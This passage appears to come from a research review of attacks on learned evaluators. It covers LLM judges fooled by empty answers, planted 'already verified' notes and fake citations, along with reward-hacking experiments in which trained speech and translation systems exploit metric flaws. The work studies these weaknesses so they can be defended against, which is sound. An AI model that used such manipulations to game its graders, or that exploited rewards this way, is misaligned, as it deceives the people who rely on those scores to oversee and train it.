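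| Questions | LLaMA3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | GPT-o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (mixed subjects) | 66.2 | 51.4 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 76.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 83.4 | 87.6 | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.7 |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 87.7 | 78.7 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 89.1 | 54.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 28.2 |

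GPT-o1 and Claude 4 accepted almost none of the empty responses on mixed subjects, but Claude 4 accepted more than a quarter on the two harder mathematics sets, and GPT-o1 accepted 17.6% on school arithmetic. Testing either judge on only one set could therefore have misled a developer. These rates are averages, and success varied widely between responses. The most successful one fooled Claude 4 on 57.7% of the MATH questions.

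Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. On real responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o accepted far fewer empty responses, but its kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.90.

Larger judges were not always safer either. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on real answers were little better than chance. Error rates rose for models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

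### How much the prompt matters

How robust a model is as a judge can depend on its prompt. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A judge that is given the question, the start of a solution and the correct answer may fill in the missing steps itself and credit them to the response. On the open questions of NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Many such questions are also hard to grade without knowing what was asked.

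Asking the judge to reason step by step, then taking a majority vote over five attempts, was unreliable. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on mixed subjects from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised the model's rate on GSM8K to 95.5%. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Prompt wording also affects robustness to other attacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of 15 attacks on 12 models in which changing only the prompt template changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A robustness figure therefore applies to a model and its prompt together, and a developer who rewrites the prompt needs to test the judge again.

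### Recent judges

Some recent judges resist simple requests for a higher mark very well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took 300 pairs of answers in which one was better and added a note to the worse one, telling the evaluator that someone had already verified the answer. Subramanian instructed every judge to ignore claims about grading, then counted how many of its previously correct verdicts the note reversed.

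The note reversed 0.4% of correct verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, 2.3% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and 2.3% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, it reversed 77.3%. On one of the two sets of answers, Haiku's overall accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present. Haiku seems to have treated the note as a sign that the answer was bad.

Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five of them, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. These models all answer the same kinds of question through the same interface, so their output format can't explain the difference. In one family, the reversal rate rose with model size, from 23% at 0.8 billion parameters to 36% at 9 billion.

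The low rates for the leading models are limited evidence of robustness, because the judges had received a warning and Subramanian used fixed notes that were not optimised against them. A more persistent attacker might do better. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) used an evolutionary search that repeatedly rewrites an attack and keeps the most successful versions. The search succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases against Gemma-3-4B, another small open model. Open models were consistently more vulnerable than proprietary ones.

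Judges that resisted such notes were still swayed by other misleading features. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for all the text-writing judges in Subramanian's comparison, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed between 58% and 91% of verdicts. Most rewrites kept the substance of the original, according to checks by GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5. But a human reader might prefer a calm answer to an angry one, so some of these changes may be reasonable. The fake citations are clearer evidence of a fault, because an invented source does not make an answer better.

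*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested whether language-model judges change their verdicts when challenged. Nine leading models judged 14 tasks, including detecting toxic language and AI-written text. Prepared objections changed their verdicts 25 to 71% of the time, and a language model that adapted its arguments succeeded 62 to 91% of the time. The changes almost always made the verdicts less accurate overall. This threat differs from the attacks above because an author usually can't argue with an automatic grader. It matters more for systems in which a judge discusses its verdict with another model.

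### Three mechanisms

These attacks exploit more than one weakness. Maloyan separates attacks that give the judge a direct command from those that manipulate the content to change its verdict. The second group covers two mechanisms worth distinguishing, which makes three in all.

- **Fragile features.** The judge reacts to particular tokens for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The optimised gibberish that earned high scores from a reward model is the clearest example.
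- **Shortcuts.** The judge relies on something that often accompanies good work, such as a confident tone, a citation or the opening of a solution, and rewards it even when the good work is missing.
- **Obeyed instructions.** The judge treats part of the text it is grading as a command, as trustworthy information about the grading, or as part of its own form.

A person can understand why a shortcut or an instruction might work, and could fall for some of them, but a fragile feature makes no sense to a reader. A warning to ignore commands can help against instructions but has no obvious effect on shortcuts or fragile features. A judge can also resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another. Opus 5.5 almost never followed the note to the evaluator, but fake citations changed nearly a third of its verdicts.

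Rewording an attack partly tests the mechanism behind it. An attack that relies on a shortcut or an instruction should still work when paraphrased, but one that relies on a fragile feature should not, because it depends on exact tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that one of their openings made GPT-4o accept 21.1% of empty responses on GSM8K, and a different phrase with a similar meaning still worked on 16.1%, which looks like a shortcut. However, when they tried the same one-word heading in four languages, GPT-4o accepted it on 40% of questions in English, 25% in Chinese, 2% in Spanish and 0.5% in Japanese. So the exact form matters as well as the meaning, at least for this judge.

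LLaMA3-70B accepted each of the four versions on 63 to 86% of the questions, but it also accepted a blank response on 88%. The judge seems to approve any response that contains no answer to check, so a list of forbidden phrases would not fix the problem.

Other attacks combine mechanisms. The null model's imitation of the judge's form belongs with attacks that work because the judge follows instructions, but its optimised prefix may exploit fragile features. Raina and colleagues' phrases for absolute scoring consisted largely of rare words of praise, so the search probably found a shortcut, though it may also have favoured those particular words for reasons unrelated to praise.

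Fragile features appear to be widespread in judges that write their verdicts as text. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that searched each judge's output probabilities for tokens that would mislead it. The tokens raised false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call this an upper bound, since more realistic tokens reached 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma. They also report that simple patterns misled text-writing judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges trained to output a score directly stayed robust. Subramanian's decision models do not write text either, but the note still misled most of them, so this design does not protect against every mechanism.

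### Is a visible phrase a small change?

An attack on an image is small if viewers don't notice it. None of these attacks on judges is small in that sense, because any reader can see the added phrase. Some researchers instead measure size by the number of words added, and four words are few compared with a whole summary. Others use fluency, as Huang and Baldwin did when they limited how much less fluent an edit could make a sentence. But neither the number of words nor fluency is a reliable measure of quality. For example, Chen and Eger's wrong numbers ruin a sentence's meaning but leave it fluent.

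A score-raising attack can show that a score is wrong however much it changes the text, as long as readers can confirm that the text did not improve. Replacing an entire answer with an empty response is a very large change, but it is still conclusive evidence against a judge that accepts it. The visibility of a change matters in practice because someone may notice the cheating, and software can sometimes detect an unnatural phrase, but it doesn't affect whether the score was wrong.

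Whether an attack is visible matters for the theory that neural judges share one weakness. The linear argument doesn't directly cover a short phrase, but it could still apply inside the model, where each token becomes a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A successful phrase can't establish this alone, because the score would rise in the same way if the judge relied on a shortcut or followed an instruction. The wide gap in reward-model scores between optimised gibberish and random tokens is stronger evidence. A note claiming that someone has verified the answer needs no such optimisation, and its success on small judges is better explained by their tendency to treat claims in the text as true.

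## Whether one attack fools several judges, and how the three media compare

Researchers can test whether judges share a flaw by building an attack on one judge and trying it on others. The flaw is probably shared if the altered input misleads many of them, and probably specific to the target if it misleads no other judge.

The linear argument gives a rough idea of how much transfer to expect. An attack on a source metric moves every input by e in the direction of that metric's weight. Suppose a target metric has weights v of equal size, and a share p of them have the same sign as the source's. The attack then moves the target's score by

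(2p − 1) · e · (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|)

which is 2p − 1 times the effect of an attack built on the target itself. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, a direct attack moved the score by 1.0 point. If the two metrics agree on only 55% of the signs, the transferred attack still moves it by 0.1 points, ten times the typical effect of random changes. Partial transfer is therefore what metrics with a slight overlap should show.

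An attack may transfer between two metrics because they share a pretrained network or ratings, or because both are right, since a change that visibly damages a picture should lower every score. Attacks that raise scores are better tests because damage can't explain a gain. An attack that fails to transfer may be weak or too specific to the metric it was designed against, so the failure doesn't show that the target metric is robust.

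### Image and video metrics

Early attacks on no-reference image metrics transferred poorly from one metric to another. *IOI* (2024), which describes a one-step attack meant to be invisible, reports low transfer between PaQ-2-PiQ, HyperIQA and TReS, and attributes this to their different architectures and to metrics using different regions of a picture. *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics* (Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2025) suggests that quality models rely on details of texture and noise, which vary greatly between models, whereas classifiers all rely on what a picture shows.

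Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, suspected another cause. The gradient of a single metric is noisy, so its fine detail may differ between metrics even when the general slope is similar. They therefore took three source metrics f₁, f₂ and f₃, added random noise u to the picture ten times for each, and averaged the 30 gradients:

ĝ(x) = (1/30) · Σₖ Σᵢ ∇fₖ(x + σuₖᵢ)

The attack then moves each pixel value up or down by about 8/255, depending on the sign of ĝ, except where ĝ is tiny or a change would be easy to see.

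Liu and colleagues prove that ĝ differs from the target's gradient by at most about (Lσ + C/σ) · √d. Here d is the number of pixel values, L limits how fast the target's gradient changes, and C is the largest difference between a source's score and the target's. Metrics that always give similar scores must therefore have somewhat similar smoothed gradients, which is a reason to expect attacks to transfer between accurate metrics. The guarantee is loose, though, because √d is nearly 400 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. Metrics that agree on ordinary photographs may also disagree on noisy copies.

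They attacked four metrics on two collections of rated photographs, CLIVE and KonIQ-10k, each time using the other three metrics as sources. The table gives the rank correlation between a metric's scores before and after the attack, so 1 means the order of the pictures didn't change. The rival is whichever of five earlier attacks changed the order most.

| Target | CLIVE, best rival | CLIVE, SEGA | KonIQ-10k, best rival | KonIQ-10k, SEGA |
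|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DBCNN | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| LinearityIQA | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LIQE | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

SEGA was the strongest attack on all four targets in CLIVE, but in KonIQ-10k it had a clear lead only on DBCNN and was beaten by a wide margin on LinearityIQA. Some of its advantage may come from using three sources when most rivals used one. Liu and colleagues also tested the rivals with three sources by averaging the changes each rival made to the image, which usually weakened the attacks. But averaging the changes shrinks them wherever the sources disagree, whereas SEGA averages the gradients first and then makes a change of the full allowed size.

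LIQE uses a transformer, and the other three metrics use convolutional networks. Because LIQE's ranking of the images changed least, Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer less well between the two architectures. However, SEGA still transferred to LIQE, moving its scores by an average of 15 points out of 100 on CLIVE and 22 on KonIQ-10k, and the KonIQ-10k shift was the largest for any target.

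More optimisation didn't always help an attack transfer to other metrics. On CLIVE, an earlier attack that optimises each picture by gradient descent barely changed the ranking of the pictures, leaving correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The one-step FGSM attack lowered them to between 0.71 and 0.91, although the two attacks did about equal damage to the pictures as measured by SSIM. Longer optimisation probably fits an attack too closely to the metric it was optimised against.

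Some of the score changes in this experiment may reflect a real loss of quality. SEGA lowers scores that start above 50, and its altered pictures had an SSIM of only 0.84 to 0.88 with the originals, so viewers might see the change and agree that quality had fallen.

Ghildyal and Liu tested whether attacks on the AlexNet version of LPIPS also fool other full-reference metrics. They warped each picture slightly, moving pixels instead of recolouring them, until LPIPS's ranking reversed. This worked on 4,658 of 11,303 samples, and they tried the 2,726 with the least visible changes on 18 other metrics. Among rankings that had originally agreed with people's, warping alone flipped 2 to 31%, depending on the metric. Adding 20 gradient steps against LPIPS raised this to between 10 and 43%.

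Pixel distance, which uses no learned features, flipped in 12% of cases under the combined attack, giving a rough floor for comparison. The VGG version of LPIPS, which is closely related to the source metric, was the most affected at 43%. But similarity to the source metric doesn't fully explain the results. PIM, which learned from consecutive video frames without human judgments, flipped in 39% of cases. The AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS, an LPIPS variant redesigned to tolerate small shifts, flipped in only 13%.

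The transferred attack flipped even fewer of WaDIQaM-FR's choices (11%), but the direct iterative attack had flipped nearly all of them. Resistance to a transferred attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to a direct one.

Attacks designed for image metrics can also work on video metrics, which is the closest these experiments come to transfer between media. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Maximization and Targeting*, Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the two kinds of metric represent pictures similarly. They fitted a linear map from the internal features of image metrics to those of video metrics on 10% of the frames, then tested it on the rest. For some pairs of layers, the correlation between predicted and actual features was as high as 0.88.

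They then altered each frame to raise the scores of image metrics, with penalties for flicker, and measured the effect on four video metrics. Scores rose by up to 27.8%, but fell for some pairs of image and video metrics. These are best-case figures, since Gotin and colleagues reported the best of 18 combinations of budget and search length for each pair. Changes at the largest budget, 20/255, may well be visible.

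One video metric, DOVER, resisted transferred attacks. Two attacks that query DOVER directly also failed to raise its score, but neither used its gradients. DOVER may be unusually robust, or a stronger attack might succeed.

### Speech predictors

Alavi and Williamson attacked SSL-MOS in two ways, and only the white-box attack also raised UTMOS scores, by 0.80 points. Their black-box attack through a codec fooled SSL-MOS but lowered UTMOS scores by only 0.004 points and DNSMOS scores by 0.048.

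SSL-MOS and UTMOS were trained on the same rated clips, so the white-box attack may have exploited fragile features that both predictors learned from them. Alavi and Williamson give no figure for the attack's effect on DNSMOS, which was trained on different ratings and would have been a better test of whether predictors share a flaw.

Two of the earlier speech experiments suggest that attacks don't transfer easily. Ochiai and colleagues' search barely changed the scores of the one predictor it hadn't used, and Klement and colleagues' attack on DNSMOS didn't affect an older version. Neither group was trying to make its attack transfer, so a search designed for transfer might do better.

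### Language-model judges

Raina and colleagues added phrases learned on FlanT5-xl to texts graded by Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. These judges are now old, but the test covered different architectures, because FlanT5-xl uses separate networks to read and write, and the Llama and Mistral models don't. The phrase aimed at dialogue continuity raised every judge's scores. Phrases aimed at overall quality worked less well on the stronger judges, and results on news summaries were mixed.

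GPT-3.5 was sometimes more vulnerable to a shorter phrase than to a longer one. Raina and colleagues suggest that the extra words fitted FlanT5-xl too closely, much as a long search on one image metric seems to overfit that metric. They tested whether optimised phrases transfer between judges only for absolute scoring, not for comparative scoring.

Later attacks transferred between judges more often. Maloyan reports success rates of up to 62.6% for attacks transferred between open models and up to 73.8% for direct attacks. Zhao and colleagues' empty responses needed no source model and misled judges from several developers, though at very different rates.

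Wang and colleagues took the pictures they had altered to fool small multimodal judges and tested them on larger judges in the same family and on GPT-5. The table shows the average change in score, in points out of 100.

| Scoring method | LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 13B | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 32B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | +13.4 | +11.4 | – |
| DSG | +6.8 | +5.6 | – |
| TIFA | +11.1 | +4.7 | – |
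| VIEScore | +1.4 | +4.6 | +0.2 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | +1.9 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Hwang and colleagues' prompt | +2.1 | +3.6 | +0.0 |

The attack transferred well within the Qwen family. It used 55% of the available room in VQAScore on the 32B model, the same share as on the 7B model it was built for. In the LLaVA family, the share fell from 96% to 41%.

Wang and colleagues also describe the GPT-5 result as successful transfer, but the numbers don't support that. Random noise alone had moved scores on the small models by up to 0.8 points, more than any of the changes on GPT-5. Transfer to a separate evaluator that combines CLIP with FlanT5 is more convincing, because its score rose from 81.8 to 88.6. But LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP network to read pictures, so here too the models have something in common.

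### The three media side by side

None of these studies tests judges of speech, images and text under one protocol. Alavi and Williamson wanted to compare their defence with Bukharin and colleagues' method for text reward models, but could not run that method on speech. They also point out that published attacks on speech predictors differ in their limits and success rules, so the results aren't comparable even for speech alone.

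The next table converts some of the earlier results to a share of each scale. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points.

| Judge | Average gain | Share of scale | Attacker's access and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: NISQA | 0.95 of 4 | 24% | Scores; 128 shifts of fixed total size |
| Speech: UTMOS | 0.14 of 4 | 4% | Same |
| Images: VQAScore, LLaVA-1.5 | 35.6 of 100 | 36% | Gradients; 8/255 per pixel value |
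| Images: VIEScore, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.7 of 100 | 1% | Same |
| Images: VIEScore, Qwen2.5-VL | 11.2 of 100 | 11% | Same |
| Text: FlanT5-xl, absolute, summaries | 1.0 of 4 | 25% | Output probabilities; four added words |
| Text: FlanT5-xl, absolute, dialogue | 1.7 of 4 | 43% | Same |
| Text: FlanT5-xl, comparative, summaries | 1.3 of 100 | 1% | Same |

These figures can't rank the media because there is no common scale for comparing four words, 8/255 per pixel value and a shift in a codec's internal numbers. The attackers' access also differs, which strongly affects the results. UTMOS's share would be 20% instead of 4% if the table used the white-box attack that carried over from SSL-MOS.

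The studies also count success differently. Alavi and Williamson count an attack as successful only if there is some independent sign of damage. Wang and colleagues report only the average rise in score, and Raina and colleagues report ranks as well.

The scales measure different things. A gain of 1.3 in the comparative row means a slightly better chance of beating a rival rather than a higher score. High starting scores also leave less room for gains, while some image metrics have no upper limit. The very large relative gain that Antsiferova and colleagues found for FPR may be due as much to the range of its ordinary scores as to the metric itself.

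Comparisons within each medium are more informative because the attack stays the same. NISQA scores rose almost seven times as much as UTMOS scores, and changing the scoring method nearly eliminated the attack's effect on both LLaVA-1.5 and FlanT5-xl. These differences are as large as any between the media, so whether a judge scores sound, images or text is a poor guide to how easily it can be fooled.

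### Three versions of the claim

The claim that neural judges share a susceptibility could mean that each judge can be misled by some inputs, that these inputs all work by the same mechanism, or that all judges are equally vulnerable.

There is strong evidence that learned metrics in all three media can be fooled. White-box attacks changed the scores of all five speech predictors, and iterative attacks raised the scores of all 15 no-reference image metrics. Among text judges, even GPT-4 preferred a constant answer to real ones. The apparent exceptions haven't been tested against attacks of comparable strength. DOVER was tested only with transferred and query-based attacks, and outside researchers can't compute gradients for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 5.5.

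But finding inputs that neural judges get wrong doesn't reveal a specifically neural weakness, because any imperfect measure is wrong about some inputs. Small changes also reverse comparisons made with pixel distance, and Wang and Simoncelli found images that expose the flaws of mean squared error without using a neural network.

The best evidence for a common mechanism is that optimised changes shift scores more than random ones in all three media, as the linear argument predicts. The earlier experiments showed this for UTMOS (speech), LLaVA-1.5 (images) and a leading reward model (text), though the evidence for text comes from that one model.

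The transfer results suggest that judges share this type of weakness, but that a change that fools one won't always fool another. Attacks transferred best between related judges, though the PIM result shows that they can also transfer between less closely related ones, and the ST-LPIPS result shows that being related doesn't guarantee transfer. Protection is similarly specific, since a speech predictor trained to resist attacks through one codec remained vulnerable to attacks through another.

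Text judges also have weaknesses that sound and image metrics lack, because they can follow instructions or give higher scores for words that usually accompany good work. Transfer between text judges is therefore weaker evidence of shared fragile features. A word of praise means much the same to any model that processes English, so a phrase containing one could fool several judges through its meaning alone, whereas tiny pixel changes have no such meaning.

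Attacks vary in severity even within a single medium. *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2022) trained a separate fixed pattern for each of seven metrics on 10,000 photographs. Three metrics were stable and four were vulnerable, including MDTVSFA, whose scores agreed best with viewers' ratings.

A metric's vulnerability also varies across tests and attacks. SPAQ was among the three stable metrics in that test, but in Antsiferova and colleagues' later benchmark, a trained universal pattern raised its scores considerably, and a ten-step attack raised them much more.

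## Experiments that train or select systems by a learned metric

Developers can exploit a metric's errors without planning an attack when they train a system to score well or keep the highest-scoring of many outputs. Experiments with training and selection are closer to everyday practice than attacks on finished recordings and pictures, and several include human ratings.

### How optimisation favours overrated outputs

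Using a metric as a training loss requires its gradients, but reinforcement learning needs only its scores. Selection also needs only scores and leaves the system's parameters unchanged.

Many recent speech and image experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The system produces a group of outputs for the same input, and the metric gives each one a score r. Each output then receives an advantage:

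A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The formula treats an output that the metric overrates exactly like one that is actually better. It also ignores the scale of the differences between scores. Four outputs that score 3.500, 3.501, 3.502 and 3.503 receive the same advantages as four that score 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5, so meaningless differences affect training as much as large ones.

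Developers often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The penalty limits how much training can change the system to raise its score.

### Speech enhancers

Alavi and Williamson trained a small speech enhancer with GRPO, using SSL-MOS as the reward. The enhancer could raise or lower 32 frequency bands in each short frame of sound. Training used no KL penalty, so preventing metric hacking depended entirely on the predictor. Over three training runs, the average reward on 824 test clips rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 dB, to about a quarter of its previous value.

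Some of the three measures of damage are more trustworthy than others. The PESQ result varied so much between runs that a 95% interval would run from a fall of about 0.65 to a rise of about 0.20. The fall in signal-to-distortion ratio was much more consistent, but this ratio penalises any departure from the clean waveform, including a harmless change of tone. Estimated intelligibility also fell consistently, by 0.057 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The enhancer probably did make the speech worse, but Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so nobody knows by how much.

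A developer who checked other learned predictors would have seen little sign of a problem. NISQA rose by 0.34 points and UTMOS by 0.02, while DNSMOS fell by only 0.08. Automatic transcripts hardly changed.

Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues studied recent text-to-speech systems in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics* (September 2026). According to Alavi and Williamson, Asonitis and colleagues found the same pattern, in which the optimised score rose as scores on a panel of independent measures fell.

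In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tuned four versions of UniSE, an enhancer that generates clean speech piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The reward was DNSMOS for the first version, UTMOS for the second, the accuracy of an automatic transcript for the third, and the sum of all three for the fourth. Twenty-one people each heard ten noisy clips, along with two enhanced versions of each clip, and chose the better version.

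The version trained on DNSMOS came last. Its Elo rating, which summarizes wins and losses, was 1335, compared with 1476 for the untuned model. That gap corresponds to winning about 31% of direct comparisons against it. The version trained on all three rewards came first, at 1571, and the UTMOS version, at 1494, was about level with the untuned model.

The roughly 210 choices were spread over ten pairings, so only the large gaps mean much. The ratings are noisy. For example, the transcript version ranked second overall but lost 60% of its direct comparisons with the untuned model. The DNSMOS version's last place is more certain, because it lost every comparison with the UTMOS and combined versions.

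Berdoz and colleagues suggest that DNSMOS responds to signs of noise suppression that a system can produce superficially, whereas UTMOS is harder to raise without making speech more natural. The combined reward also raised another enhancer's score on personalised DNSMOS from 2.96 to 4.36, which they take as evidence that the gains carry over to a metric outside the reward. But personalised DNSMOS is closely related to DNSMOS and may overrate the same outputs, so the listeners' preference for the combined version is much better evidence.

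Combining rewards is the usual remedy, but without listeners it is hard to tell whether it has worked. In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of enhancer on DNSMOS alone. Its score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 steps. They call this level implausible, and it is well above the 3.2 or so that Klement and colleagues give for clean studio speech. Adding rewards for the speaker's identity and the spoken content brought the final DNSMOS score to 3.55, and measures of both also improved. But 3.55 is almost as high as the score they call implausible, and there was no listening test to show that the remaining gain was real.

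### A hand-built metric fails in the same way

PESQ is a hand-designed metric that contains no neural network. It matches the loudness and timing of a recording to those of the clean original, passes both through a model of hearing, and adds up the differences. PESQ should be safe to optimize if metric hacking affects only neural metrics.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, tested this by training the same enhancement network on two different losses. One was the ordinary squared error between the output and the clean speech, and the other was a differentiable version of PESQ. They also scored the results with POLQA, PESQ's official successor.

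| Measure | Noisy input | Trained on squared error | Trained on PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio | 8.4 dB | 18.8 dB | −19.8 dB |

Ten audio experts scored the results from 0 to 100 and rated the output of the network trained on PESQ lowest, below even the untreated noisy recordings. The network had learned to add high-pitched artefacts that PESQ barely penalises.

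De Oliveira and colleagues trained a third network to raise PESQ while making the distortion as large as possible. The network learned to add one extremely loud click at the start of a recording, which produces a high score. PESQ estimates loudness from total energy, so the click disrupts its matching of the two recordings, and PESQ underestimates the differences between them. A later step multiplies the click by zero, so the click never counts as an error.

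This flaw comes from a particular design decision and has little to do with the theory that many tiny changes add up along a gradient. De Oliveira and colleagues found a different loudness estimate that fixes it, but that would not stop the artefacts from the network trained directly on PESQ, which exploits another weakness. DNSMOS correctly rated both networks' output below the noisy input. The neural metric was the reliable one here because nobody had optimised against it. PESQ was a useful check on Huang and Toda's attack on UTMOS for the same reason.

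### Translations that suit every reference

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation systems on seven scores, one after another. They used minimum risk training, which minimises

Σ P(ŷ | x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

Here x is the source sentence, y is the human reference, and P is the probability that the system assigns to its translation ŷ. The loss Δ is larger when ŷ has a worse metric score. The system generated 12 candidates for each sentence, and training moved probability towards those with better metric scores.

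Most metrics remained reliable under this, but BLEURT did not when the system translated from English into German. BLEURT's average score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, the system produced one of two nearly identical passages of garbled praise for a hotel instead of a translation. BLEURT scored this text between 0.83 and 0.90, close to the top of its usual range, even when the reference was a single letter or a string of digits.

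Training on BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, had a similar result. When translating from German into English, the system often just repeated the name of a holiday island. Yan and colleagues did not have people rate any of these outputs, but human ratings weren't needed to show that a hotel review was the wrong translation of a news report.

The paper traces the two failures to different causes. The translation system's training data contained many hotel reviews, which made sentences like those easy for it to produce. BLEURT's developers generated much of its training data artificially from translation data, which may be why BLEURT does not penalise the same sentences. BARTScore's failure seems to come from its design, because it measures probability and so favours text that is very easy to generate, such as repetition.

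Under both explanations, training collapses in this way only if the metric overrates some output and the system can produce that output by chance. This also fits the collapse of Zhao and colleagues' training run, in which nearly every response became the same empty opening.

Results differed widely between metrics. Systems trained on BLEURT to translate into English stayed stable. Training on COMET raised COMET by 13% and two versions of a related metric by about 10%, but lowered BLEU by 15%. A fall in BLEU alone may be harmless, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. Yan and colleagues suggest that COMET may be more robust. However, a stable training run is weaker evidence about a metric's robustness than a collapse, because COMET can still overlook wrong names and numbers, as Chen and Eger showed.

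### Choosing a translation with the metric that grades it

Many translation systems now generate several candidates and let a metric choose. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, the metric compares each candidate h with M other samples y₁ … y_M from the same system, as if they were human references, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest average:

[u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_M)] / M

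Here u is the metric's score. People tend to prefer translations chosen with good metrics to the system's default output, but it is a problem if the researcher also uses the same metric to report the improvement.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term *metric interference* for using the same or related metrics to both tune and evaluate a system. They generated 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and used different metrics to select one. Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEURT from 72.9 to 72.6. Selecting with BLEURT raised BLEURT to 74.3 and lowered COMET slightly. Scores from two other families of neural metrics rose slightly in both cases.

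The same happened with language-model judges. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, was used to choose Chinese-to-English translations, its average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score for those translations fell by 0.8 points.

COMET and chrF, a formula that counts shared character sequences, agreed for about 63% of sentences on whether the translation chosen with COMET was better or worse than the default. When they disagreed, COMET usually rated the chosen translation higher than the default and chrF rated it lower. As a result, sentences with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. When ordinary systems differ by that much, people normally prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they replaced chrF with human ratings from a translation contest, which shows that COMET overrated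 the translations it was used to choose.

A common precaution is to select outputs with one metric and grade them with another. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested five metrics in both roles on English-to-German translation, with 256 candidate translations per sentence. The table shows how much each score differed from the score of the system's ordinary output.

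| Chosen by | BLEU | chrF | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| chrF | +0.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| BLEURT | −1.4 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +7.4 | +2.0 |
| COMET | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +8.0 |

Each metric's score rises most when that metric is used to select the translations. COMET rises by 8.0 points when translations are selected with COMET, but by 2.0 or less when they are selected with any other metric. Part of that difference may come from COMET selecting better translations, and the rise of 3.3 in BLEURT suggests that its selections are good. But BLEURT and COMET were trained on similar data, so their agreement may partly reflect shared errors. Pombal and colleagues found that translations selected with BLEURT also had inflated COMET scores relative to their chrF scores,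 though less so than those selected with COMET. They warn that evaluating with a related metric can be as misleading as evaluating with the metric used for selection.

Soetedjo and colleagues chose from 256 candidates throughout and increased the number of samples used for comparison from 4 to 256. All the scores improved. Adding samples mostly makes the average less noisy, so these results don't directly test their argument that a larger search gives a metric more chances to go wrong.

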